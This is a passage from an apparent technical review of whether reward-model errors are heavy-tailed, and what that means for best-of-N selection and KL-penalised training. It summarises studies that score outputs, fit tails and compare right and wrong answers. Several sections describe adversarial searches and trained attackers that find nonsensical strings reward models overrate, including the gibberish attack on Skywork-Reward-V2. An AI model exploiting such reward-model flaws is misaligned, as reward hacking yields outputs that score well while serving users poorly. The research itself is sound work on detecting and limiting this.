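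An earlier forum post on the theorems reported on the upper tails of two reward models, with about 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Their maximum scores were below 100, which the post called consistent with light tails. The post also said that current open reward models probably don't have heavy-tailed error, a more direct claim about the error than the paper later made.

However, a maximum below 100 is weak evidence against a heavy tail. Suppose the chance that a score exceeds t is t⁻³, which is a heavy-tailed power law. One score in a million would then exceed 100, so all 30,000 scores in a sample would stay below 100 about 97% of the time. The number 100 also has no meaning until we know the reward model's scale. For some models, the final layers may cap the score below 100.

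Later papers have cited these results in opposite ways. Zhou writes that Kwa and colleagues found current reward models to be light-tailed in practice, which leaves out some of their caution. Zhang and colleagues cite the same paper in their introduction when they list reward-model scores as one place where heavy tails arise. In their experiments section, though, they write that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on the kinds of prompts they were trained for. The theorems in Kwa and colleagues' paper are about heavy tails, but its measurements mostly point to light ones, which may explain why it has been cited for both claims.

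### Scoring every one-token answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) limited responses to a single token so that they could score every one instead of sampling. They used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. The models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and nine were in the top twenty on RewardBench in January 2025.

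The aim was to learn what reward models value, but the score distributions are also informative about the tails. The table gives statistics for the scores over the tokens that all the models share. The standard deviations are the square roots of the published variances.

| Reward model | Mean score | Standard deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 1.9 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | −9.3 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
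| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −30.4 | 3.5 | 0.88 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | −18.7 | 2.4 | 1.12 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 16.6 | 3.1 | 1.13 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | −0.14 | 0.18 | 1.76 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | −14.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | −6.8 | 1.6 | 1.67 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.03 | below 0.04 | 1.06 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | −5.3 | 1.4 | 1.46 |

The reward models score on very different scales. A score of 10 would be below average for QRM-Llama3.1-8B but hundreds of standard deviations above average for ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, so a statement such as "no score exceeded 100" cannot be compared across models. Seven of the ten models have negative mean scores. For Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, even a score five standard deviations above the mean would be negative, so the scores would have to be shifted before using the Hill estimator, which requires positive values.

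All ten distributions have a positive skew, or a longer right tail. The pattern held for two other prompts, which asked for the best and the worst thing ever. Christian and colleagues say that a long right tail may be appropriate in a reward model, since training maximises expected reward and so depends most on distinctions among high scores.

We can't tell from skewness whether a tail is heavy. The exponential distribution is light-tailed but has a skewness of 2, more than any of these models, and a symmetric heavy-tailed distribution can have a skewness of zero. The highest scores are slightly more informative. GRM-Llama3.2-3B gave its highest score, 3.36, to "freedom". That is about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean in the table. The highest of 128,000 scores would typically be about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean if the scores were normally distributed, and about 11 if they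 were exponentially distributed. So this model's upper tail reached further than a normal distribution's would, but not as far as an exponential's.

The tail also consisted largely of reasonable answers. "LOVE" and "LIFE" came right after "freedom", and "imagination" ranked not far below them. A long right tail can therefore contain responses that deserve their scores, at least when the question is this simple.

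Because the researchers scored every token, the distribution has no sampling error, and they can't have missed a higher one-token score. But it gives every token equal weight, as in the random-token samples from Pythia and Starling. A language model answering the same question would put most of its probability on a few ordinary words, so the tail of the scores under that policy could be quite different.

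There are too many longer answers to score them all, so Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring ones with a modified version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, using GRM-Gemma2-2B as the reward model. The highest-scoring one-token answer had scored about 4.6. The best string of two or three tokens they found scored 9.4. When they searched much longer strings, with a prompt that no longer asked for one word, the best score was only 9.7. That string was an ungrammatical mixture of phrases about authentic love, imperfection and friendship. They also searched for low scores and found a string of code fragments that scored −17.0.

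These searches found no sign of scores running away as responses get longer, which agrees with the search on Starling. But they covered only one reward model and a few prompts, and the method can easily stop at a sequence that no small set of replacements would improve.

### Newer samples from language models

The closest thing to a more recent tail test is in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, where Li, Qian and Mou (2026) predict the results of best-of-N. They wanted to estimate the best score among many responses after drawing only a few. This required a formula for the upper tail, so they checked whether a normal distribution would describe it well enough.

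One probe used two partial responses that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, had written to a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. For each partial response, the researchers sampled 5,000 completions and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model. They then compared the scores with a normal distribution, first using the whole sample and then only the top 20%.

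| Partial response | R² for all scores | R² for the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9851 | 0.9957 |
| Second | 0.9707 | 0.9989 |

R² measures how closely the points on the Q-Q plot follow the line, with 1 meaning a perfect fit. The upper tails were closer to normal than the distributions as a whole. Nine more partial responses to randomly chosen problems from the same competition showed a similar pattern. The main body of the scores was often far from normal, but a normal curve fitted the top 20%.

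With R² values of 0.996 and 0.999, the top 20% of scores seem to thin out faster than an exponential distribution, which would give an R² of about 0.98 against a normal one in a very large sample. But these values don't rule out a heavy tail, since a Student t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom has one and would give more than 0.999. With a sample of 5,000, the fit describes only scores that occur at least once in a few thousand responses, and the normal shape beyond that point is an assumption.

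Li and colleagues have some indirect support for the assumption. Their search method uses the fitted tail to choose which partial response gets more samples. On the AIME problems, with a budget of 500 samples per problem, it reached a total score of 91.2, compared with 61.5 for a version that chose partial responses by their average score. The estimated tail therefore contained useful information about the best achievable scores. But at this budget, the method needs to predict only the top few hundredths or thousandths of the distribution.

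Each of these samples also starts from one fixed partial response, and the scores can have a light tail at every starting point but a heavy tail overall. A Student t variable, for example, is normal given its variance, but it has a power-law tail because the variance differs from draw to draw and is sometimes very large. If the spread of the scores varied in the same way between partial responses, the combined scores would have a power-law tail too. Li and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the spread never exceeds a fixed limit. Checking that assumption would take many more than eleven starting points.

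*BEACON* (2025), which presents a method for deciding when to stop sampling responses, includes another informal check. It plots scores from a Nemotron reward model and finds that a normal distribution fits them reasonably well, with a mean and variance that depend on the type of question. For an occasional question, most responses scored well and a few scored far lower, as with Starling's scores for Llama outputs. The method is designed to tolerate these low outliers, because only the high scores affect its final choice of response.

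These measurements contain no information about true utility. Li and colleagues treat the reward model as an oracle and leave its errors to future work. Yano and colleagues also compare the score tails of correct and incorrect responses, a comparison that requires knowing which responses are correct.

### One reward model, two tails

Skewness, Q-Q plots and search results depend on the reward model, and can also depend heavily on the source of the text. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to attack Skywork-Reward-V2, whose scores had a nearly normal upper tail in Li and colleagues' samples. The attack passed the response's token IDs directly to the reward model without the prompt, which let the language model find strings that made no sense as text but scored well. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the resulting scores was clearly heavier than a normal distribution's.

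The two findings are compatible because Li and colleagues sampled completions from an ordinary language model, while Zhang and colleagues sampled from a policy that had already learned to produce high scores. The theorems on catastrophic Goodhart concern the distribution before optimisation. The attack shows that unusually high-scoring strings exist, but not how often the base policy would have produced them, and the KL divergence needed to produce them depends on that probability.

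For the same reason, a measurement on one base policy may not hold for another. A developer who used Skywork-Reward-V2 to train a different language model, or to train on conversations instead of competition mathematics, would need a new sample of scores.

### The lack of a repeat

No one appears to have published a repeat of the Pythia and Starling probes on current reward models. Later studies tested newer and larger models, but each covered only part of the original test. Christian and colleagues searched for high scores and weighted all tokens equally in their distributions. Li and colleagues sampled from a language model, but only for mathematics problems and from fixed beginnings. *BEACON* relied on visual inspection of its plots.

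Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle to repeating this work on more models. Kwa and colleagues needed about 5 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, to produce their plots, and another 8 hours for the search. At that rate, ten models of similar size would take around 130 hours.

A repeat could also improve on the original analysis. Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a generalised Pareto distribution nor checked whether their estimates were stable as the threshold changed. Their samples were large enough for both. Even the smallest sample, the 16,000 scores for Llama's outputs, would leave 800 above the 95th percentile, more than Zhou's minimum of 500. That is enough to tell a normal distribution from the power law t⁻³, because their fitted indices differ by nearly 0.5.

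## What could the probes have missed?

Repeating the probes with better statistics would still cover only the outputs that someone sampled or found by searching. The highest scores could belong to outputs too rare to appear in a sample, or to outputs for prompts that nobody tried.

### Scores too rare to sample

If a type of output has probability p under the base policy, a sample of n outputs misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So if a type never appears in 16,000 samples, we can be 95% confident only that p is below about 0.0002. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a probability is far below 1/n, the observed frequency is almost always zero, whether the true value is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

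Suppose that ordinary outputs have standard normal scores, but one output in a million is of an odd type that scores 1,000. A sample of 16,000 has a 1.6% chance of containing one. Otherwise the scores will look normal on every plot. Yet a policy that produces the odd type 1% of the time has a mean score about 10 higher than the base policy's, and its KL divergence is only

0.01 log(0.01 / 10⁻⁶) + 0.99 log(0.99 / (1 − 10⁻⁶)) ≈ 0.08 nats

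If every score were standard normal, a policy with that divergence could raise the mean by at most about 0.4. A sample without the odd type would also understate the standard deviation, because the odd type adds 10⁻⁶ × 1,000² = 1 to the variance, as much as all the other outputs together.

The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities. In every row, producing the odd type 1% of the time raises the mean by about 10.

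| Probability of the odd type | Chance that 16,000 samples include it | Cost of raising it to 1% | Largest gain at that cost if all scores were normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 0.04 nats | 0.27 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15% | 0.06 nats | 0.34 |
| 1 in a million | 1.6% | 0.08 nats | 0.41 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0016% | 0.15 nats | 0.55 |

As a type of output that scores 1,000 becomes rarer, the chance that the probes include it falls almost in proportion to its probability, but the KL divergence needed to exploit it grows only with the logarithm of the inverse probability. A single such type doesn't make the score heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but it affects a KL penalty in much the same way as a heavy tail would.

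A bound calculated from the reward model's final layers could rule out such a score. If nothing could score above 82, as in the earlier example, the one-in-a-million type would add at most 0.8 to the mean at a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. That is only about twice the gain possible with normally distributed scores.

Larger samples would help up to a point. For a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million type of output, we would need about three million outputs, which would take around 200 hours of processor time at the speed of the probes by Kwa and colleagues. A one-in-a-billion type would take more than 20 years on one processor. Training can also draw more outputs than a probe. At 512 responses per step, a run draws a million in about 2,000 steps, which gives it a 63% chance of producing a one-in-a-million type even if training has not yet made that type more likely.

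There are other ways to estimate very small probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, where plain sampling is impractical. One of its methods splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. It measures what fraction of samples pass a first threshold, discards the rest, draws new samples from those that passed, and repeats with a higher threshold. If one in ten passes at each of six thresholds, the estimated probability is one in a million. The paper estimates how often a language model produces a particular output, so the method would need adapting to reward scores.

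### Best-of-N can look safe until N is large

Best-of-N exploits rare outputs much less than training can, because it multiplies an output's probability by at most N. In the example above, training could multiply that probability by 10,000 with almost no divergence.

*Whether or Where?* proves a related result, the invisible-tails lemma. Suppose utility has a minimum and a maximum, and we change the utility of responses only in the top fraction δ of scores. The mean utility of best-of-N then changes by at most

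(maximum − minimum) × (1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ) ≤ (maximum − minimum) × Nδ

This holds because best-of-N returns a response from the top fraction δ only if at least one of the N draws comes from there, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ. If none do, the change makes no difference.

For example, suppose utility lies between 0 and 1 and the top one in a million responses by score are worthless. Compared with a reward model whose top responses are all perfect, best-of-512 loses at most about 0.0005 utility, while best-of-1,000,000 loses 0.63. Best-of-512 rarely samples one of these worthless responses, so the flaw does almost no harm at N = 512, but a test at N = 512 would almost certainly miss it.

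A corollary in the paper shows that no finite pool of responses can establish how best-of-N behaves when N exceeds the pool's size. For any pool size K and any tolerance, another possible relationship between score rank and utility gives the same results within that tolerance for every N up to K, but under it the selected response's utility falls back to the average of a random draw as N grows further.

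Such a relationship arises if a small fraction of the errors come from a heavy-tailed distribution. If utility is bounded and the errors are normal and independent of it, the utility of best-of-N approaches its maximum as N grows. If even a tiny fraction follow a power law instead, utility eventually falls back to its average without selection. Halving that fraction only doubles the range of N over which the lemma guarantees that the two cases look alike.

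Utility can keep rising until N is very large, even when all the errors are heavy-tailed. In the paper's simulations, it was still rising at N = 512 when the errors followed a Student t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom. The paper's rule of thumb puts the peak near N = 1/P(T > √ν), where T is a standard Student t variable with ν degrees of freedom. The rule gives 11 for ν = 3 and 26 for ν = 5, close to the exact peaks of 11 and 22–24 in a right-or-wrong example. For ν = 30, it gives about 330,000.

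Kwa and colleagues saw the same delay in their own simulations. They drew utility and error independently, with a standard deviation of 2 for utility and, in most cases, 1 for error. In those cases the score had a correlation of 0.89 with utility, so the simulated reward model was very good by ordinary standards. They tried values of N from 1 to 65,536, with 100 trials for each.

With normal errors, utility kept rising. With lognormal errors or Student t errors with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, it rose and then fell. The decline began at an N of around 100 or 1,000 in five of the six combinations of error and utility. In the sixth, where the Student t error had 5 degrees of freedom and the utility was heavy-tailed, the reported peak is around 100,000, which can only be approximate because it is beyond the largest N the paper reports testing. Utility never rose clearly above its starting point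 when the errors followed a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite.

Someone who stopped at N = 64 would therefore have seen best-of-N improve utility with most of the heavy-tailed errors, as it did with normal ones. The researchers also knew the true utility of every draw in these simulations, which they did not in the probes of Pythia and Starling.

### Why a failed search is weak evidence

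A search can find outputs far too rare to sample, but it covers very little of the space of possible outputs. Kwa and colleagues put the number of possible token sequences at more than 10²⁰⁰⁰. Even at the 133-token length they searched, a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 10⁵⁹⁹ sequences. Whether a search finds the highest scores therefore depends on how well the method guides it.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) show how much the search method can matter in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They looked for bad responses with good scores, using a stronger reward model as the standard of true quality. A response counted as a success if its score was above average and its true quality was more than 1.96 standard deviations below the mean. On the test prompts, two older methods, which replace words with synonyms or change the style of a text, never succeeded in 50 attempts per prompt.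 Continuing ordinary training far past its best point succeeded on 1.3% of prompts. A language model trained specifically to find such responses succeeded on every prompt.

Someone who had tried only the weaker methods would have thought the reward model was robust, so one method's failure is little evidence of what another would find. The gradient-based search used on Starling was not one of these methods, so the comparison does not show that this search was weak.

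A stronger search has since found much higher scores in a newer reward model. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to produce text that would score well after a fixed scrambling of its tokens. The target was an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The table shows the average scores over 100 prompts.

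| Text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 2,048 random tokens | −3.42 |
| Answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 | 17.48 |
| Nonsense found by the search | 43.78 |

All 800 nonsense responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, while none of the random sequences did. The reward model clearly overestimated the nonsense responses, and sampling random tokens would not have revealed these errors.

Length may matter too. In a second version of the attack, the nonsense averaged 33.64 at full length but only about 7 when cut to 1,792 tokens, and every shorter version tested also averaged less than GPT-5's answers. The search on Starling was limited to 133 tokens, so it could not have found nonsense that needs to be long to score well. But the attack trained its language model on the scores of full-length responses, so short nonsense might still score just as well.

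Whether such nonsense matters under a KL penalty still depends on its probability under the base policy. If each of its 2,048 tokens were as improbable as those in the best sequence found for Starling, about 10 nats each, producing it 1% of the time would result in a KL divergence of around 200 nats. If the base policy's mean score were 17, this would raise it by less than 0.3. The actual divergence could be much lower, because the nonsense consists largely of repeated fragments, and language models tend to continue a repetition once it has started.

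Another limitation of the Starling search is that it maximised only the score. A policy under a KL penalty benefits from outputs that combine a high score with a reasonable probability under the base policy. The search may have missed a sequence with a slightly lower score that the base policy was far more likely to produce. A search for catastrophic Goodhart would have to consider both score and probability.

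The probability of a single sequence can also greatly understate the danger. The best Starling sequence had a log-probability of about −1,340. If each of its 133 tokens could be replaced by any of 100 equally improbable tokens without lowering the score, there would be 10²⁶⁶ such sequences, with a combined log-probability of about −727. Producing one of them 1% of the time would then require a KL divergence of 7 nats instead of 13. For Starling, the gain would still be tiny. A reward model that overrated a whole style of writing could be more dangerous, because a style includes an enormous number of sequences, some of them quite probable. The gradient-based searches described earlier covered only Starling and GRM-Gemma2-2B.

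### What each kind of text represents

Random token sequences differ from both typical outputs and the worst case. Skywork scored them far below both good answers and optimised nonsense. The upper tail of their scores could be lighter or heavier than that of the base policy's scores. If a reward model overrates repetition or flattery, random tokens will almost never reveal it, because they hardly ever form a repeated phrase or a compliment. If it overrates some mixture of code fragments, random tokens might produce that mixture more often than a chat model would. Sampling tokens independently could also explain why Pythia's scores looked normally distributed. If a score is roughly the sum of small contributions from 1,024 independent tokens, the central limit theorem makes it nearly normal, regardless of how the reward model scores real sentences.

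Christian and colleagues tested one-word answers and found that more common English words tended to get higher scores. The relationship was statistically significant in all ten reward models when the question asked for the best thing ever, in eight when it asked for the greatest and in seven when it asked for the worst. A language model uses common words more often, so its answers would probably include more of the high-scoring words than a uniform sample of words would.

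The Llama outputs aren't ordinary chat responses either. Llama was continuing five random tokens instead of answering a user, and the length limit made its outputs shorter than many real answers. A developer would want the tail for full-length responses to the prompts used in training, which neither the random tokens nor the Llama outputs provide.

### Pooling scores from different prompts

Scores that are normal for each prompt can look heavy-tailed when pooled. Suppose every prompt's scores are normal with mean zero, but the standard deviation is 1 for 90% of prompts and 3 for the rest. Fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the top 5% of either group, by matching the mean and variance, would give a tail index of about −0.13, as it would for any normal distribution. The same fit to the top 5% of the pooled scores gives about +0.13. With 800 exceedances, the standard error is about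 0.04, so an analyst could confidently but wrongly conclude that the tail follows a power law.

We can work out exactly when such a pool is heavy-tailed. Let W be the variance of the scores for a randomly chosen prompt. If the scores for each prompt are normal with mean zero, then

E[exp(aU)] = E[exp(a²W/2)]

The left side is finite for some positive a exactly when the pooled scores are light-tailed, and the right side is finite for some positive a exactly when the variance W is light-tailed. So the pooled scores are heavy-tailed if and only if the variance is heavy-tailed across prompts. At the boundary, an exponentially distributed variance gives pooled scores with exactly exponential tails.

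Even then, the heavy tail would not allow catastrophic Goodhart, provided the average variance is finite. A policy cannot choose its prompts, and on a prompt with variance W a divergence of d can raise the mean score by at most √(2Wd). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average gain over all prompts is then at most

√(2 × average variance × average divergence)

This bound goes to zero as the divergence does, however the policy divides it among the prompts. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the average variance is 1.8, so the gain is at most about 0.54 when the average divergence is 0.08 nats.

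Pooling scores across prompts can also hide a heavy tail. In a sample of 500 prompts with 32 responses each, suppose the scores are standard normal for 499 prompts, while for the last prompt a score exceeds t with probability t⁻³ for any t above 1. That prompt supplies only about seven of the 800 scores in the top 5%, and there is a 60% chance that none of its scores exceeds 4, which is about the highest score expected from the normal prompts. The pooled sample could easily look normal, although a policy could reach an arbitrarily high score on that prompt with almost no divergence.

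Putting every prompt on the same scale doesn't solve the problem, because rescaling can hide how extreme a score is. Subtracting each prompt's mean removes arbitrary differences in level but leaves differences in spread. Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation removes the differences in spread too, but an extreme score inflates the standard deviation used to rescale it. Among n scores, none can be more than (n − 1)/√n sample standard deviations above the mean. With 32 responses per prompt, that limit is about 5.5, however high the top score is.

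Examining each prompt separately, as Hsu and colleagues did, avoids these problems but requires many responses to each prompt. Averaging utility across prompts causes a similar problem. *Whether or Where?* notes that utility may peak early for easy prompts and late for hard ones, so the average curve can have several turning points, and an N chosen from it could be too large for the easy prompts.

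An analyst also needs enough prompts, no matter how many responses each one has. If one prompt in 1,000 has a heavy tail, a random sample of 500 prompts has a 61% chance of including none of them. The two probes by Li and colleagues covered eleven partial responses to mathematics problems. Even if they had chosen all eleven at random and known for certain that each had a light tail, up to 24% of such partial responses could still have heavy tails, at 95% confidence.

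## What can be learned when utility is known for some outputs?

A program can check the answers to some tasks, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or a coding exercise with tests. We then know the true utility of each output as well as its score, so we can study the errors directly.

### Wrong answers as a sample of errors

Take all the wrong answers to one mathematics problem. If only correctness matters, they have the same utility v, and the score of each is v plus its error:

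P(X > t | V = v) = P(U > t + v | V = v)

Among wrong answers, the scores therefore have the same distribution as the errors, shifted by v. We can classify the tail without knowing v, because a shift doesn't change whether a tail is heavy or light.

A log-survival plot makes the tail visible by showing, for each score s, the logarithm of the fraction of wrong answers that score above s. It is the earlier exponential quantile plot with its axes exchanged, so a heavy tail makes the curve flatten out, and the plot needs just as many observations. An unknown v only moves the curve sideways.

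Right-or-wrong utility is bounded, so the error is heavy-tailed exactly when the score is, and we could establish that without labels. With labels, we can also see which answers the large errors affect. Overestimating an answer does harm only if the answer is wrong, because a selector may then choose it. Yano and colleagues point out that best-of-N can keep improving under heavy-tailed scores if the heavy tail belongs to the right answers.

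An answer marked "wrong" may have a slip in the last line or be complete nonsense. If the answer with the slip has higher utility, some of the difference between their scores reflects that rather than error.

### The quantile curve and the tail excess

*Whether or Where?* audits real reward models on checkable tasks. The audit ranks the responses to each prompt by score and lets Q(u) be the average utility at quantile u, so that Q(0.99) is the average utility of responses at the 99th percentile. The average utility of best-of-N is then

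∫ Q(u) · N uᴺ⁻¹ du, from u = 0 to u = 1

The factor N uᴺ⁻¹ is the probability density of the highest rank among N draws. At N = 64, 47% of the weight is above the 99th percentile. The paper proves that the average utility of best-of-N can fall as N grows only if Q falls somewhere, and that this average never has more turning points than Q.

The tail excess summarises the top of this curve. It is the average utility of a chosen fraction of responses with the highest scores, minus the average utility of all responses. If it is negative, the highest-scoring responses are worse on average than responses chosen at random.

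Because the curve and the tail excess depend only on ranks, they measure whether the highest scores go to good responses but don't measure the tail of the error. This is enough to predict the results of best-of-N, but not of training under a KL penalty.

### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

The main data came from PPE, a public collection with 32 responses to each prompt. Llama 3 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini wrote the responses. The prompts covered five tasks, with about 500 prompts each: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, multiple-choice questions from many subjects, instruction following and Python programming. Thirteen reward models on five tasks gave 65 combinations. The tail excess was the average correctness of the four highest-scoring responses minus that of all 32.

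Only six combinations had a negative tail excess, all in Python programming. In the table, rank accuracy is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong program in which the right program scored higher.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Tail excess | Best N | Fall in correctness from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
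| Starling-7B | 39% | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |

Four of the six reward models gave the wrong program the higher score more often than not, so selection did harm from the start, and the errors were not confined to rare, extreme scores. Only Eurus-7B met the paper's strict test for a rise followed by a fall. The 95% confidence interval for the size of its fall was 0.018 to 0.100.

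Kwa and colleagues studied the reward model Starling-7B, whose scores for Llama's text looked light-tailed. Yet on Python problems, the program it scored highest out of 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than one picked at random. The light tail in their sample therefore did not indicate whether the model would give high scores to good answers on another task.

The high-scoring wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and more of them were valid Python with a written description of the function. The tail excess also depended on which model wrote the program. For Eurus-7B, it was +0.130 on Llama's programs and −0.127 on Claude's.

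The researchers then used half the prompts to predict where a limit on N would help on the other half. They measured the predictions by the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The tail excess reached 0.983 and rank accuracy 0.972. The spread of the highest scores, which needs no labels, reached only 0.355 (confidence interval 0.133 to 0.589, which includes chance), so it did not help find the combinations in which high scores were misleading. All these figures are imprecise because a limit clearly helped in only nine of 130 tests.

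### A failure that depended on the input format

In a separate experiment with larger pools, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, wrote 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and each of 1,319 school-level problems. Four reward models scored the answers to both problem sets, with and without the question, which made 16 conditions.

Best-of-N showed a statistically clear decline in only one case. Tulu-3 8B, scoring MATH-500 answers without seeing the question, chose correct answers most often at N = 4. By N = 256, the proportion of correct choices had fallen by 0.0597 (95% confidence interval 0.0316 to 0.0878). With the question included, the same reward model did best at N = 64, and the later fall was too small to distinguish from zero.

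The change of format, rather than the missing question, may have caused the reward model's failure in the original answer-only condition, which presented each answer as if a user had written it. When the researchers instead replaced the question with "[Question omitted]" and kept the usual chat format, the fall was only 0.0082, with an interval that included zero. A probe that gives text to a reward model in an unusual format may likewise find errors that would not occur in training.

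### What 32 responses per prompt cannot show

The highest-scoring of 32 responses lies, on average, at the 97th percentile of scores. Suppose 70% of high-scoring responses are correct, but the top 0.1% are all wrong. With 32 responses per prompt, this flaw lowers the average correctness of the four highest-scoring responses by about 0.006 and the accuracy of best-of-32 by about 0.02. But best-of-5,000 would choose a wrong answer more than 99% of the time. The invisible-tails lemma implies that no pool of responses can rule out a similar drop in accuracy when the highest-scoring response is chosen from a larger pool.

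Pools of 32 responses are also too small to show the shape of the error's tail. If half of the responses are wrong, each prompt supplies only 16 errors, and if prompts are pooled, differences in their spread can again imitate a heavy tail. The researchers recommend a log-survival plot of low-utility responses but do not estimate the tail's slope from the 32-response pools.

### Ten thousand answers per problem

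Yano and colleagues used much larger pools, with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. They took these from an existing collection of mathematics and programming tasks and scored the responses with six reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench 2.

The table describes the scores for answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to MATH problems. The standard deviations are the square roots of the published variances.

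| Reward model | Mean, right | Mean, wrong | Standard deviation, right | Standard deviation, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO-Llama3.1-8B | −2.1 | −3.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.07 | −1.0 | 0.93 | 1.3 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 11 | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 6.1 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-4B | 17 | 11 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 8.3 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

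The paper gives the same statistics for two other sets of answers, which makes 18 comparisons in all. Right answers had the higher mean score in all 18, but wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. The scores of wrong answers were also more spread out on about 80% of individual problems.

This is direct evidence that error and utility are not independent. If they were, the scores of right and wrong answers would have the same distribution apart from a shift, and therefore the same variance. On these tasks the reward models violate independence, as Kwa and colleagues suspected real reward models do.

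Yano and colleagues also examined the shape of the errors by fitting several distributions to the scores of answers by Pythia 12B, an older open model. For wrong answers scored by Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, a normal distribution passed the Anderson–Darling test on 8.6% of problems. A Student t distribution, which allows heavier tails, passed on 9.4%, and a skewed normal distribution passed on 41%. The scores therefore seem to have departed from normality mainly because they were asymmetric, not because they had heavy tails. But the published likelihoods imply that each fit used only about 300 wrong answers, of which three would be in the top 1%.

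Neither paper includes a log-survival plot of wrong answers' scores, although the collection with 10,000 responses is public and large enough for one. A problem with 5,000 wrong answers would have 250 in the top 5%, so an estimate of a tail index near zero would have a standard error of about 0.06.

### When wrong answers overtake right ones

Best-of-N chooses correctly when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution is roughly the mean plus √(2 log N) standard deviations. If right answers have the higher mean (μ) but wrong answers the larger standard deviation (σ), the best wrong answer eventually catches up. Setting the two maxima equal gives the turnover formula of Yano and colleagues:

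N* = exp((μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²))

For a mean gap of 1 and a standard-deviation gap of 0.3, the exponent is 1/(2 × 0.09), or about 5.6, and N* is about 260. N* is extremely sensitive to the standard-deviation gap. It falls to about 23 if that gap is 0.4 and rises to about 270,000 if it is 0.2.

Accuracy does not peak at N*, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose half of all answers are right and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3. Accuracy then rises from 50% for a single draw to a peak of about 71% near N = 15. After that it falls slowly, to about 64% at N = 260 and 50% at around N = 3,000. Both score distributions in this example are light-tailed.

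### Guessing the labels from the scores

Someone using best-of-N to answer a new question has no labels, so Yano and colleagues estimate the two groups from the scores. They fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores drawn so far, treating the component with the higher mean as the right answers and the other as the wrong ones. After at least 32 responses, the method stops sampling if the wrong-answer component has the larger standard deviation and the estimated N* is no greater than the number of responses drawn.

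The method assumes that right answers score higher on average, which was false in 11% of the cases in the data. In 1.4% of cases, right answers had a lower mean score but a wider spread. This is the worst situation for the method, because it might stop sampling when more samples would help.

Even when right answers score higher on average, the fitted components may not separate right from wrong. They could separate long answers from short ones, or two ways of solving the problem. Small samples also add noise. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, the estimated gap of 0.3 would have a standard error of about 0.3 with 16 answers of each kind, even with perfect labels.

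With Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B and a budget of 8,192 responses, early stopping reduced computation by 28% and left overall accuracy unchanged at about 37.3%. On the problems where the researchers identified reward hacking, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N fell from 15.8% at N = 32 to 3.7% at N = 8,192. Early stopping raised the final figure to 7.9%, recovering about a third of the loss.

### Subtracting one reward model's scores from another's

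When nobody can check the answers, a second reward model offers another way to study error. If both models score the same output in the same units, then

U₁ − U₂ = (V + X₁) − (V + X₂) = X₁ − X₂

True utility cancels, whatever its distribution. Suppose the two errors are independent, and let m be the median of X₂. Whenever X₁ exceeds t + m and X₂ is at most m, the difference exceeds t, so

P(X₁ > t + m) ≤ 2 · P(U₁ − U₂ > t)

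Therefore, if the difference has a light upper tail, so does the first model's error. This inference holds regardless of how error and utility are related, unlike the earlier inferences from a single score.

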